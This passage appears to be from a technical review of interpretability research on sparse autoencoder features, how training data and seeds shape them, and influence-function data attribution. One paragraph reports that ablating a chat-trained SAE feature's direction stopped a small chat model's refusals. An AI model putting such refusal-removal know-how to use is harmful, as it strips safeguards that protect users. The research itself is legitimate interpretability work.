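The figure of a quarter depends on Liu and Deng's choice to set each threshold at the median of one layer, so it shouldn't be taken as the share of monosemantic features. The requirement for similar spellings also favours features for words such as "your" and "yours" over features for concepts such as negation.

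In a preprint, Hoang and colleagues asked whether a feature has the same effect each time it is active. They studied three types of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each context, they ran the model once with the SAE's full reconstruction and once with a single feature removed from it, then recorded the change in the next-token scores. Using the reconstruction in both runs keeps the remainder $e$ from distorting the comparison.

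Few features changed the output in one consistent direction. Features involved in recalling which country a city belongs to more often had structured effects, but these usually spanned several directions. Features involved in copying or in following rules given in the prompt mostly had scattered effects. Scatter is expected for copying, because the correct output is a different word each time. A copying feature might still consistently support one operation, so scattered effects alone don't make it polysemantic. There is less evidence on copying and rule-following, because the selection procedure left between 4 and 78 features per task, compared with thousands for cities and countries.

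Effects that vary by context make it risky to predict what a feature does from when it is active. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, a preprint, compare two ways of predicting an intervention's effect. One fits a straight line to the relation between a feature's activation and the log-probability of the answer across many prompts. They call this a probe, although its target is the model's output rather than a labelled concept. The other uses the gradient of the output:

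$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x)^\top \nabla F(x)\right]$$

Here, $\Delta(x)$ is the change that the intervention makes to the activation, and $F$ is the log-probability of the answer on a standardised scale. The gradient plays the same role as $\nabla\varphi$ in an influence function, except that the intervention changes the activation instead of the parameters.

If two features are always active together in the prompts, no statistic computed from those prompts, including correlation, can determine which of them affects the output. An intervention can change one without the other, and the gradient predicts the effect of that change.

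Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on four pairs of models and SAEs by setting single features to zero. When this changed the output, the gradient predicted the sign of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. Much of the probe's low score may come from cases where it predicted no change rather than the opposite sign. The probe reads the feature only at the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active earlier but not at that token.

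In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical selection method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making "Turkish" less likely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, and it illustrates that a feature's rank may not match its effect on the output, but not how often this happens.

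In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took questions that Gemma 2 9B answered correctly and set ten features to zero. 92% of the answers stayed exactly right when they chose the ten most active features, but only 51% did when they ranked features by activation multiplied by gradient. This too shows that a list of the most active features can leave out many of those that matter for the answer.

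Gradients help only if they are taken of the quantity being studied. In the preprint *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features in GPT-2 Small. They used several attribution methods, some based on gradients, to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. They then changed the features and measured how strongly the language model itself favoured "wonderful" over "awful". With the more flexible of the two probes, the methods agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). Their scores had a correlation of at most 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and none of the methods significantly predicted the effects' direction.

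This needn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who differentiated the language model's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed's scores explain a separate classifier, which may use information that the language model doesn't use when it predicts the next word.

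## Which documents shape the features an autoencoder learns?

An interpretable feature found by one SAE can be missing from another trained on the same model. The features an SAE learns depend partly on the text researchers run through the model and partly on the SAE's random starting weights. To trace a feature to particular documents, we have to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the starting weights.

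### Same text, different random seed

Paulo and Belrose (ICLR 2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. Features have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing their features first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature in one SAE its own partner in the other and maximizes the total similarity of the pairs. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder columns gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both.

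By this rule, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. The earlier 30% figure comes from SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per input, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

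Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A good label therefore doesn't mean a second training run would learn the same feature.

For the preprint *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each of 16,384 features, they measured the share of the other SAEs that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average was about 75%. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42%, because the models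 and dictionary sizes differ and this matching rule ignores the encoder.

The features that rarely recurred mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable features, because they are active less often, and reconstruction and prediction still suffered much less than when the stable features were removed. The labels of these rarer features often mentioned fragments of words. Together, their directions spanned much the same subspace in every run, so they weren't pure noise. Different seeds seem to divide the same region of activation space in different ways, which fits Bhalla and colleagues' suggestion that a manifold can have several equally good tilings. If so, the training text might explain why an SAE has features in that region, and the seed might explain which particular features it has.

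### Same model, different text

In the forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, Cho (2025) compared how the seed and the training text affect the features an SAE learns. Cho trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 Small, mostly on one layer, and counted a feature as matched if its decoder direction was close enough to any decoder direction in the other SAE. The comparisons below are for dictionaries of 12,288 features.

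| What differed between the two SAEs | Features matched |
|---|---|
| Seed only, both trained on TinyStories | 56% |
| Seed only, both trained on OpenWebText | 55% |
| The Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| TinyStories or the Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |

TinyStories is a synthetic collection of stories, and the other three datasets are large collections that consist wholly or partly of web text. Even the two most similar datasets in the table produced SAEs that agreed less than SAEs trained with two different seeds. Cho used the same seed for the Pile and RedPajama SAEs, so different starting weights can't explain their low overlap. The percentages are probably slightly too high, since several features could match the same partner. The comparison also covers only one model, GPT-2 Small.

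A low match rate doesn't show whether the missing features matter. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested one concept that does matter, refusal, in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. This small chat model has a known "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The researchers trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LmSys-Chat-1M, a dataset of chatbot conversations, using 400 million tokens each and identical settings.

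The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. The chat SAE's most relevant feature was active just before a refusal. Removing its direction from the model's activations stopped refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. An SAE trained on the *base* model with chat text also reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the *chat* model with the Pile, so for this concept the training text mattered more than the choice of model.

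Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE to learn a feature for them. Their interim forum report uses only one SAE per dataset, so chance may explain some of the difference, though it would be surprising if chance explained all of such a large gap.

The effect of the random seed also depends on the SAE's training text. In *FaithfulSAE*, a paper from a student workshop at the ACL conference, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text that the model itself had generated. They found that SAEs trained with different seeds agreed more when the training text was closer to what the model had learned from.

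All of this concerns whole datasets. A dictionary can depend heavily on whether the training text contains conversations without depending much on any one conversation. Attributing features to individual documents needs separate evidence, and so far there is very little.

### An attempt with influence functions

In December 2025, an applicant to a research fellowship applied influence functions to the parameters of an SAE. The applicant later posted the application on the forum LessWrong and claims it is the first data attribution study of SAEs. The work is unreviewed and took about 20 logged hours, and the applicant has since described the project as far too complicated for its purpose. It is still worth examining closely because it directly investigates which documents shaped a feature, and its problems would also arise in a larger study.

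The language model was Gemma 2 2B, and the SAE was a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 features on layer 3, from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs. The parameters $\theta$ in the influence formula were the SAE's, so the applicant took gradients through the SAE and used EK-FAC to approximate the curvature.

The main experiment covered 20 features and about 10,000 documents from the Pile. For each feature, the query was its highest activation in a document. The applicant compared the 200 most influential documents with the 200 top-activating ones using the Jaccard overlap. This is the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on at least one, or $n/(400-n)$ if the lists share $n$ documents. The mean was 0.468 ± 0.190, which corresponds to about 128 shared documents. If the 0.190 is a standard deviation, features one deviation below and above the mean share about 87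 and 159 documents.

The application gives the overlap expected by chance as about 0.02, but the correct Jaccard figure is about 0.01. Two random lists of 200 from 10,000 documents share four documents on average, which is 2% of each list but $4/396$ of the two lists combined. So the observed overlap is further above chance than the applicant thought. Random lists are also the wrong comparison, which is the more serious problem.

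### Why the two lists would overlap anyway

We can see this from the gradients for the encoder row $w_j$ of one feature. Suppose the feature is most active in the query text at a token with model activation $x_q$. When the feature is active, $f_j(x_q) = w_j^\top x_q + b_j$, so the gradient of $f_j(x_q)$ with respect to $w_j$ is $x_q$.

Now take a training document with tokens $t$, and let $e_t$ be the remainder that the SAE leaves at each token. The gradient of the squared reconstruction error is

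$$\nabla_{w_j} L = -2\sum_{t\,:\,f_j(x_t)>0} (d_j^\top e_t)\,x_t$$

The sum includes only the tokens on which the feature is active. The L0 penalty adds nothing to this gradient, because a tiny change in $w_j$ doesn't change how many features are active. If we leave out the curvature for simplicity, the document's influence through $w_j$ is

$$2\sum_{t\,:\,f_j(x_t)>0} (d_j^\top e_t)\,(x_q^\top x_t)$$

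A document therefore scores highly if it activates the feature, the SAE reconstructs too little of the feature's direction there, and the model's activation resembles the one in the query. A document that never activates the feature scores zero. Including the curvature lets such a document have some influence through other features, but documents that activate the feature still have a large advantage.

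This changes what we should expect by chance. Suppose a feature is active in only 313 of the 10,000 documents. Two lists of 200 picked at random from those 313 would share about 128 documents on average, the same as in the experiment. The application doesn't report how many documents activated each feature, so we can't tell how much of the overlap is due to chance. An overlap this large would need another explanation for features that are active in thousands of documents.

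Overlap is also to be expected because the queries were themselves top-activating documents, apparently from the same pool of 10,000. Documents that resemble the queries then score highly, and a query document is likely to rank high for influence on itself. The applicant pointed out this circularity and called it one of the method's biggest limitations.

The other reason is the loss. An early logbook entry records that the applicant used the sum of squared feature activations as a stand-in for the SAE's training loss. The final write-up doesn't specify the loss for this experiment, so the stand-in may still have been in use. Its gradient is

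$$\nabla_{w_j} L_{\text{stand-in}} = 2\sum_{t} f_j(x_t)\,x_t$$

This gradient contains the feature's own activation in place of the reconstruction error, so ranking documents by the gradient's size is nearly the same as ranking them by activation.

The two losses can rank documents in opposite orders. Suppose document A activates the feature at one token with a strength of 10, and the SAE's error there has a component of 0.1 along the feature's direction. For document B, the activation is 2 and the error component is 1.5. If both tokens resemble the query equally, A's score is five times B's under the stand-in, but B's is fifteen times A's under the real reconstruction error. The stand-in also describes a different kind of training, since squared activations are minimised by switching every feature off.

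The logbook gives the example of a feature from *A is for Absorption* for the word "short". The documents that most influenced it included Wikipedia articles on short films, short stories and cost curves. The applicant took this as a sign that the method had traced the feature to its origins, but a search for documents that activate the feature would probably have found similar articles.

### Was the SAE trained on these documents?

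The SAE was probably not trained on the Pile documents, at least not deliberately. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report that they trained the SAEs of this width on 4 billion tokens of text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, an earlier Google model. When they later tested their SAEs on parts of the Pile, they noted that it was a different dataset from the one used for training. The application nevertheless calls the Pile documents the SAE's training documents. Some of them may be in both collections, but the application doesn't identify any.

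An influence score for a document outside the training set estimates the effect of adding that document with a small weight. It can't show that the document shaped the feature, because the SAE may not have been trained on it. The curvature also came from Pile documents, not from the SAE's training text.

The experiments also all used a single SAE, so they can't show why features split differently from one training run to another, which was the applicant's original question. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so comparing this one with others in the collection wouldn't reveal the effect of the seed either.

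### Pushing features together and apart

The last experiment avoids the circular choice of queries because its query, the cosine between two features' decoder directions, doesn't depend on any text. Its loss is the SAE's reconstruction loss. The applicant chose the 25 pairs of features that looked most like split versions of a single feature, judging by their directions and activations, and another 25 pairs at random. For each pair, the applicant scored 1,000 Pile documents and kept the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring.

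A few cases were interpretable. One pair had a feature for statistical analysis and a feature for mathematical expressions. Both were active on the same double hyphens in the document that most increased their similarity, but on different tokens in the document that most decreased it. For a pair of features about numbers, however, the documents that most increased and most decreased similarity looked alike, with the features active on the first and second digits of dates. The random pairs showed no clear pattern.

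The applicant then checked whether this difference held in general, using a coactivation score that is high when two features are equally active on the same tokens. The scores gave no evidence that it did. The summary at the top of the application still lists the pattern as a key takeaway, citing the small case studies. It also suggests that specific documents drive features to split or merge, which the experiment doesn't support.

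The gradients give a reason to doubt the hypothesis in the first place. For decoder columns of length one, and again without the curvature, the influence of a token on the cosine between $d_i$ and $d_j$ through the first column is

$$2 f_i(x)\; e^\top\big(d_j - (d_i^\top d_j)\,d_i\big)$$

This is large when feature $i$ is active and the SAE has left out something in the direction of feature $j$. That can easily happen when feature $j$ is off, as in feature absorption. So documents can push two directions together without activating both features on the same tokens.

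The summary and the body also give the signs of the scores opposite meanings. In the summary, the documents with the most positive scores pull the two features together, and those with the most negative scores push them apart. In the body, negative scores mark "push" documents, which increase the similarity, and positive scores mark "pull" documents, which decrease it. The body's definitions fit the applicant's description of the double-hyphen example, but they may not match the code. Someone would have to check the code, or repeat some of the documents in training and see which way the directions move.

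### What retraining would settle

Retraining an SAE is much easier than retraining a language model. The SAE is small, and the language model stays frozen, so a direction means the same thing before and after. A researcher could first train an SAE on a known set of documents, so that the candidates are all training data, and score each document's influence on a chosen feature. They could then retrain the SAE from the same seed, with the remaining documents in the same order, leaving out one of three groups of equal size: the most influential documents, top-activating documents without high influence scores, or random documents.

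If removing the influential documents changed the feature's direction and its activations on held-out text more than removing the top-activating documents or random ones, the scores would be useful for identifying documents that a search by activation misses. If removing the top-activating documents had just as much effect, the influence calculation would have added nothing. If removing random documents did too, the scores would have failed to identify the documents that matter most to the feature. The same procedure could test whether removing the documents that supposedly push two features' directions together moves those directions apart.

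The closest existing work is a preprint from October 2026. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on small fractions of the usual data and matched their features to those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose. The results for Gemma 2 2B, with randomly chosen activations, were:

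| Training tokens | Shared features, ReLU | Shared features, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these sizes, so an SAE can perform almost as well with largely different features. In two of the preprint's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of features, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights. If so, fixing the seed isn't enough to keep the features the same when the data changes this much.

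It is unclear how much of the difference comes from having less text. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each selected activation once and kept the number of training steps the same. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an SAE trained for one pass on 1% of the activations would also have trained for about 1% as long.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared random selection with a method that picks activations far from those already chosen. This method favoured unusually large activations, and the resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less well but more often scored better on automated explanation. So the choice of data matters as well as the amount. But they selected individual activations by their geometry, without regard to any particular feature, and didn't test influence scores.

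Removing a few documents is a far smaller change. For example, 200 documents of 1,000 tokens each make up 0.04% of a training run of 500 million tokens. Their effect could easily be smaller than the variation between runs, so an experiment would need many features, several seeds and perhaps thousands of removed documents. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song et al., 2025) argues for prioritizing agreement between independent runs and proposes a standard measure of it. For attribution, that agreement would determine the smallest effect an experiment could detect.

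## Which pretraining data make a model develop a given internal component?

Retraining an SAE can't show which pretraining data led the language model to produce the activations that the SAE describes. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a peer-reviewed ICML paper, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimate which pretraining samples made a model develop a particular component, then retrain the model with those samples removed or repeated. They retrain only to study attention heads. They also apply the method to two SAE features, but only examine the highest-scoring samples.

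### Replacing the test loss

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head has query and key matrices, which determine the tokens it draws on, and value and output matrices, which determine what it passes on.

An induction head is an attention head that helps the model continue a repeated sequence. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then occurs again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it.

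To trace a component, Chen and colleagues first choose a metric that identifies the component and tracks its formation. A projection then isolates the component's own parameters, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$, and a probing function $f_{\text{probe}}$ measures how well the component does its job on a set of inputs $D$. The influence of a training sample $z$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{MDA}}(z, D) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} L(z)^\top\, \hat{H}_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f_{\text{probe}}(\theta, D)$$

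The probing function replaces the test loss as the query. The gradients and the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature, $\hat{H}$, are computed over only the component's parameters. A positive score predicts that giving the training example $z$ more weight would strengthen the component.

For an induction head, the metric uses random strings of 8 to 20 tokens, each repeated once. It averages the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. The probe also uses repeated random text, but it measures how much the head's output directly raises the score of the correct next token. Only the probe would detect a head that attends to the right place but doesn't raise that score.

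| Choice | Induction head | Previous-token head | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Attention to the token after the earlier occurrence | Attention to the preceding token | Average or peak activation on texts expected to activate the feature |
| Parameters | Query, key, value and output matrices | Query and key matrices | The feature's encoder and decoder weights |
| Probe | Contribution to the correct next token in repeated random text | Attention to the preceding token in random text | The feature's activation, or how well the SAE reconstructs its input |

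Restricting the calculation to a few matrices reduces the compute needed. Tracing took about 12 GPU-hours for a model with 14 million parameters and 384 for one with 7 billion. But it also leaves out indirect effects. For example, a sample that strengthens a previous-token head may help an induction head that depends on it, but the induction head's score won't include this effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the omission and argue that adding up effects along the whole path would make it hard to tell which head a sample had affected.

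### Deleting and repeating the influential samples

Chen and colleagues tested the scores on the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million parameters. Because induction heads form abruptly, the researchers scored only the training samples from around the time the heads formed. For the smallest model, these were the 1,024,000 samples used in steps 1,000 to 1,999.

They then repeated the training with the original data order and random seed. In the deletion runs, they masked the gradients of the highest-scoring samples (100,000 for the smallest model) so that the model learned nothing from them. In the repetition runs, they inserted extra copies of high-scoring samples at a chosen point, step 900 for the smallest model. They did the same with random samples in control runs, so extra training alone can't explain any advantage of the repeated samples.

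Deleting the influential samples delayed or suppressed the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating random samples had little effect. Previous-token heads responded in the same way. The deletions removed at most 10% of the samples in the period studied, while the largest model's repetition run repeated 100,000 of 819,200 samples, or 12%. Even 100,000 samples fill only about 98 of Pythia's 143,000 pretraining steps.

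Repetitive text probably helps a head that copies repeated sequences, so Chen and colleagues tested whether a simple search for repeated phrases could find samples as useful as those chosen by influence scores. They built a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the influential samples, also taking entropy and subject domain into account. The influential samples had the strongest effect. Samples selected with a probe that measured only the head's attention also worked less well. So what the head passes on seems to matter for identifying its training data, as well as where it attends.

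These results may not carry over to other behaviours. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, a September 2026 preprint by Luo, Wang and colleagues, reports that samples chosen by influence functions often have little advantage over random ones when researchers change the samples' weight in training. Its authors include all three from the original paper.

### Faster formation, similar final scores

The heads eventually reached similar scores whether Chen and colleagues deleted the influential samples or repeated them. In another run, they masked a random 95% of the samples during part of the formation period, and the induction score still rose. The influential samples therefore affected how soon a head formed, but the model could form one without them. Their description of the head's final formation as a collective property of the training distribution fits this evidence better than their claim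 that the samples are necessary for its development, which is too strong.

Influence was nevertheless concentrated, with the top 10% of positively scored samples accounting for up to half of the total positive score. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML files with long encoded strings, program code, database records and meaningless runs of the same few letters. One LaTeX sample was a topology question that kept repeating the same symbols. Someone cleaning a dataset might well discard some of these samples as noise.

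A further experiment suggests that the structure of these samples matters more than their subject. Chen and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the patterns in the smallest model's 2,000 most influential samples and then write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text during training raised the induction score at the end of the period by 10% to 16% in the four models.

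Patterns from the smallest model raised the largest model's score by 10%, but patterns from the largest model itself raised it by only 3%. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that different models respond to the same structures. The result is also a slight problem for the method, because we would expect a model's own influence scores to best predict what helps it.

The samples selected as influential for one induction head largely overlapped with those for other induction heads, and much less with those for unrelated heads. Deleting or repeating these samples also affected the other induction heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened while others grew stronger, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. Someone who measured only that head could conclude that the model had lost an ability that other heads had taken over. The same mistake could happen with SAE features,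 since an SAE can split a concept across several features.

Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token with its average loss over the first 50. This ability improved when the induction heads formed sooner and worsened when they formed later. They treat this result as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. However, they changed the data rather than the heads directly, and repetitive text might also improve the use of context through other components. They accept that such confounders are possible.

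### The two SAE features

Chen and colleagues' proposal for SAE features has a problem that doesn't arise for attention heads. An attention head's matrices are part of the language model, but a feature's encoder and decoder weights belong to the SAE. The language model's pretraining loss doesn't depend on them. If $L$ is that loss, then

$$\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} L(z) = 0$$

for every sample, and all the influence scores are zero.

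If the loss were the SAE's reconstruction error, the scores would be nonzero, but they would estimate which texts shape the SAE's dictionary, as in the fellowship project. Another option is to feed the SAE's reconstruction back into the language model, so that the model's predictions depend on the SAE's weights. The scores would then estimate how a text would change the SAE if the SAE were trained to support those predictions. Neither option identifies the pretraining data that made the language model represent the concept. Chen and colleagues don't specify which loss they used.

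The formula can be applied to the intended question if the probe is the feature's activation and $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ is the language model's parameters in the layers up to the SAE.

The evidence for SAE features consists of six short excerpts in an appendix, three for each of two features of an SAE on Pythia 70M. The excerpts for feature 9500 all contain LaTeX formulas. Those for feature 31939 contain many line breaks. They are arithmetic exercises with their answers, a passage with what looks like a chapter heading, and index entries about *Australopithecus*. Chen and colleagues describe the SAE experiments as preliminary and the excerpts as a qualitative sanity check. They didn't test the scores causally by retraining a model with these samples deleted or repeated.

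The scores may not have done better than a search for texts that activate the features. If the calculation used the reconstruction error and the SAE's weights, texts that activate a feature would have a large advantage, as in the fellowship project. A LaTeX feature's top-activating examples would probably include LaTeX too. The line-break feature may even be a single-token feature like those Heap and colleagues found in untrained networks.

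Chen and colleagues took the samples that scored highest for one induction head and scored them for every other attention head. The scores were roughly ten times higher for induction heads than for most others. Scoring the LaTeX samples for other SAE features in the same way would take little compute, and it would show whether the samples are specific to feature 9500 or have large effects on many features.

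### Dating a feature

If researchers know when a feature appeared, they can look for its causes in the data the model had seen by then. But they can't simply apply an SAE trained on the finished model to earlier versions, because the directions in activation space may have changed.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, a peer-reviewed paper that appeared at ICLR 2026, avoid this problem with a crosscoder. This is a variant of an SAE that learns one set of features for several sets of activations, in this case from saved versions of the same model, called checkpoints. For a checkpoint $c$ with activation $x^c$,

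$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\, x^c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

The code $f(x)$ is the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own decoder, so a feature can point in different directions at different checkpoints. Its decoder column also varies in length, whereas in the usual SAE the length is fixed at one. If the feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, the sparsity penalty pushes the column's length at that checkpoint towards zero. Ge and colleagues use this length to measure how strongly the feature is present.

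In crosscoders trained on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, some features were present in the random starting weights and mostly faded during training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most feature directions turned sharply, becoming almost perpendicular to their earlier directions. An SAE trained on the final model could therefore miss an early version of a feature and make the feature seem to form later than it did.

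In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that respond to repeated sequences, as induction heads do, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The induction heads that Chen and colleagues studied had formed by about step 2,000, but they were in much smaller models, so the timings aren't directly comparable. More complex features tended to appear later. In a sample of 100 features, the correlation between when a feature peaked and its complexity, as rated by a language model, was 0.31.

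A feature's importance can peak at a different point in training from its strength. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025, later published at ACL 2026), Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut trained crosscoders on small groups of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each. They estimated how much removing a feature would harm the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, then compared this effect across checkpoints.

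In Pythia 1B, a feature for prepositions had almost no effect after 1 billion or 4 billion training tokens, but a clear one after 286 billion. The model's accuracy on the task had already levelled off by 4 billion. A researcher who used accuracy to date when the model learned grammar would therefore miss later changes in how it does the task. Bayazit and colleagues warn that their results depend on the checkpoints they chose, and that their gradient-based estimates don't guarantee a causal effect.

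### Why a date doesn't identify a cause

Text that a model is trained on only after a feature has appeared can't have caused it to appear, though it may have strengthened or altered the feature. Any earlier training text could have contributed. Even the interval between checkpoints in which the feature appeared can contain a lot of text. Ge and colleagues' last eight checkpoints are about 14,000 steps apart, which at 1,024 samples per step is about 14 million samples per interval.

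The data in that interval also needn't be unusual. Chen and colleagues found influential samples spread evenly through the period in which the induction head formed, although the head formed abruptly. They suggest that the effects of such samples build up gradually until they reach a threshold. A component may also depend on another that has to form first, as induction heads depend on previous-token heads. The last samples before a feature appears may therefore be no more responsible for it than much earlier ones.

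The effect of a sample can reverse during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Lee, Smith and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to predict the properties of animals and plants. While the network was learning to distinguish animals from plants, training on "dog" improved its predictions for "sparrow", since both are animals. Later, when it was learning to distinguish mammals from birds, training on "dog" made those predictions worse. An influence score computed from the finished network is a single value, so it would not show this reversal.

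Instead of an inverse Hessian, Lee and colleagues used a measure based on many parameter settings close to each checkpoint. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on training sample $i$ and $\varphi$ is the query, the sample's influence is

$$-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i, \varphi)$$

so a sample has a positive influence if settings that fit it better also tend to have a higher $\varphi$. They tested the measure by removing a sample for only a short part of training. Removal had the largest effect when it coincided with the peak in the sample's estimated influence.

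In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later steps. All of the replacements worked better than random samples, so the step a sample originally came from seemed to matter little. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, which concerns when the network learns from a sample, because Chen and colleagues trained the model on every set of replacements in the same 100 steps.

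## Which fine-tuning examples push a model towards a chosen concept?

The preprint *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's activation as the query and takes gradients through the model's own parameters. It studies fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a much smaller dataset. Attribution is easier to check for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because researchers can score every example in a small dataset and use little compute to retrain the model on a filtered version.

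An earlier paper, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), applied the same basic idea to an image classifier. It fitted a probe to a hidden layer, then traced the probe's predictions to the classifier's training images.

### A direction as the query

Suppose we want to know which examples make a model more "evil", one of the two traits that Kowal and colleagues study. We choose a layer, a direction $v$ that represents the trait in that layer's activation space, and a test text $q$. If $a(q)$ is the model's activation on the test text, the query is $v^\top a(q)$, which measures how far the activation extends along $v$. The influence of a training example $z$ is then

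$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(q)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Kowal and colleagues call this Concept Influence. It is positive if extra weight on $z$ would move the activation further along $v$.

The direction can come from a probe, an SAE feature or a persona vector. To make a persona vector, researchers start from a plain-language description of a character trait and collect activations from responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people use persona vectors to monitor and steer models and to screen training data.

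If $v$ is the detector row $w_j$ of an SAE feature, the query is the feature's activation without its bias and threshold, so the query has a nonzero gradient even when the feature is off.

Concept Influence still needs test texts. Kowal and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer a set of questions, used a language model to judge how strongly each answer showed the trait, and averaged the gradients over the highest-ranked answers. For comparison, they computed ordinary influence functions on answers chosen in the same way, with the loss as the query instead of a direction. The hope is that a direction will favour fine-tuning examples that share the trait over those that merely share words with the answers.

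### From gradients to a dot product

Kowal and colleagues also show how Concept Influence relates to two much cheaper methods. Let $J_q$ and $J_z$ be the matrices of derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters, on the test text and the training example. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the activation. For parameters up to the chosen layer, the chain rule gives

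$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\,v^\top J_q\, H^{-1} J_z^\top g_z$$

**Dropping the curvature.** If we replace $H$ with the identity matrix, we get

$$-\,v^\top M g_z, \qquad M = J_q J_z^\top$$

This ignores how strongly the other training examples resist a change, as did the version of Koh and Liang's experiment in which every image of a seven looked helpful.

**Dropping the link between the texts.** The matrix $M$ describes how a push on the activation in the training example carries over to the test text through the parameters they share. We can see this most easily for a single linear layer, $a = Wh$, where $h$ is the layer's input. In that case

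$$M = (h_q^\top h_z)\, I$$

so the push carries over in proportion to how similar the two inputs are. Suppose two training examples push equally hard along $v$, but the first has an input similarity of 0.9 with the test text and the second has 0.1. The first should get nine times the score. If we replace $M$ with the identity, they tie. An example with a negative similarity would even get the wrong sign. The score is now $-v^\top g_z$, and the test text has dropped out entirely.

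**Replacing the gradient.** Let the training example consist of a prompt $p$ and a response $y$, and let $y'$ be the response that the model itself would give. Training pushes the model away from $y'$ and towards $y$, so Kowal and colleagues replace the gradient with the difference between the activations on the two responses:

$$v^\top\big[a(p, y) - a(p, y')\big]$$

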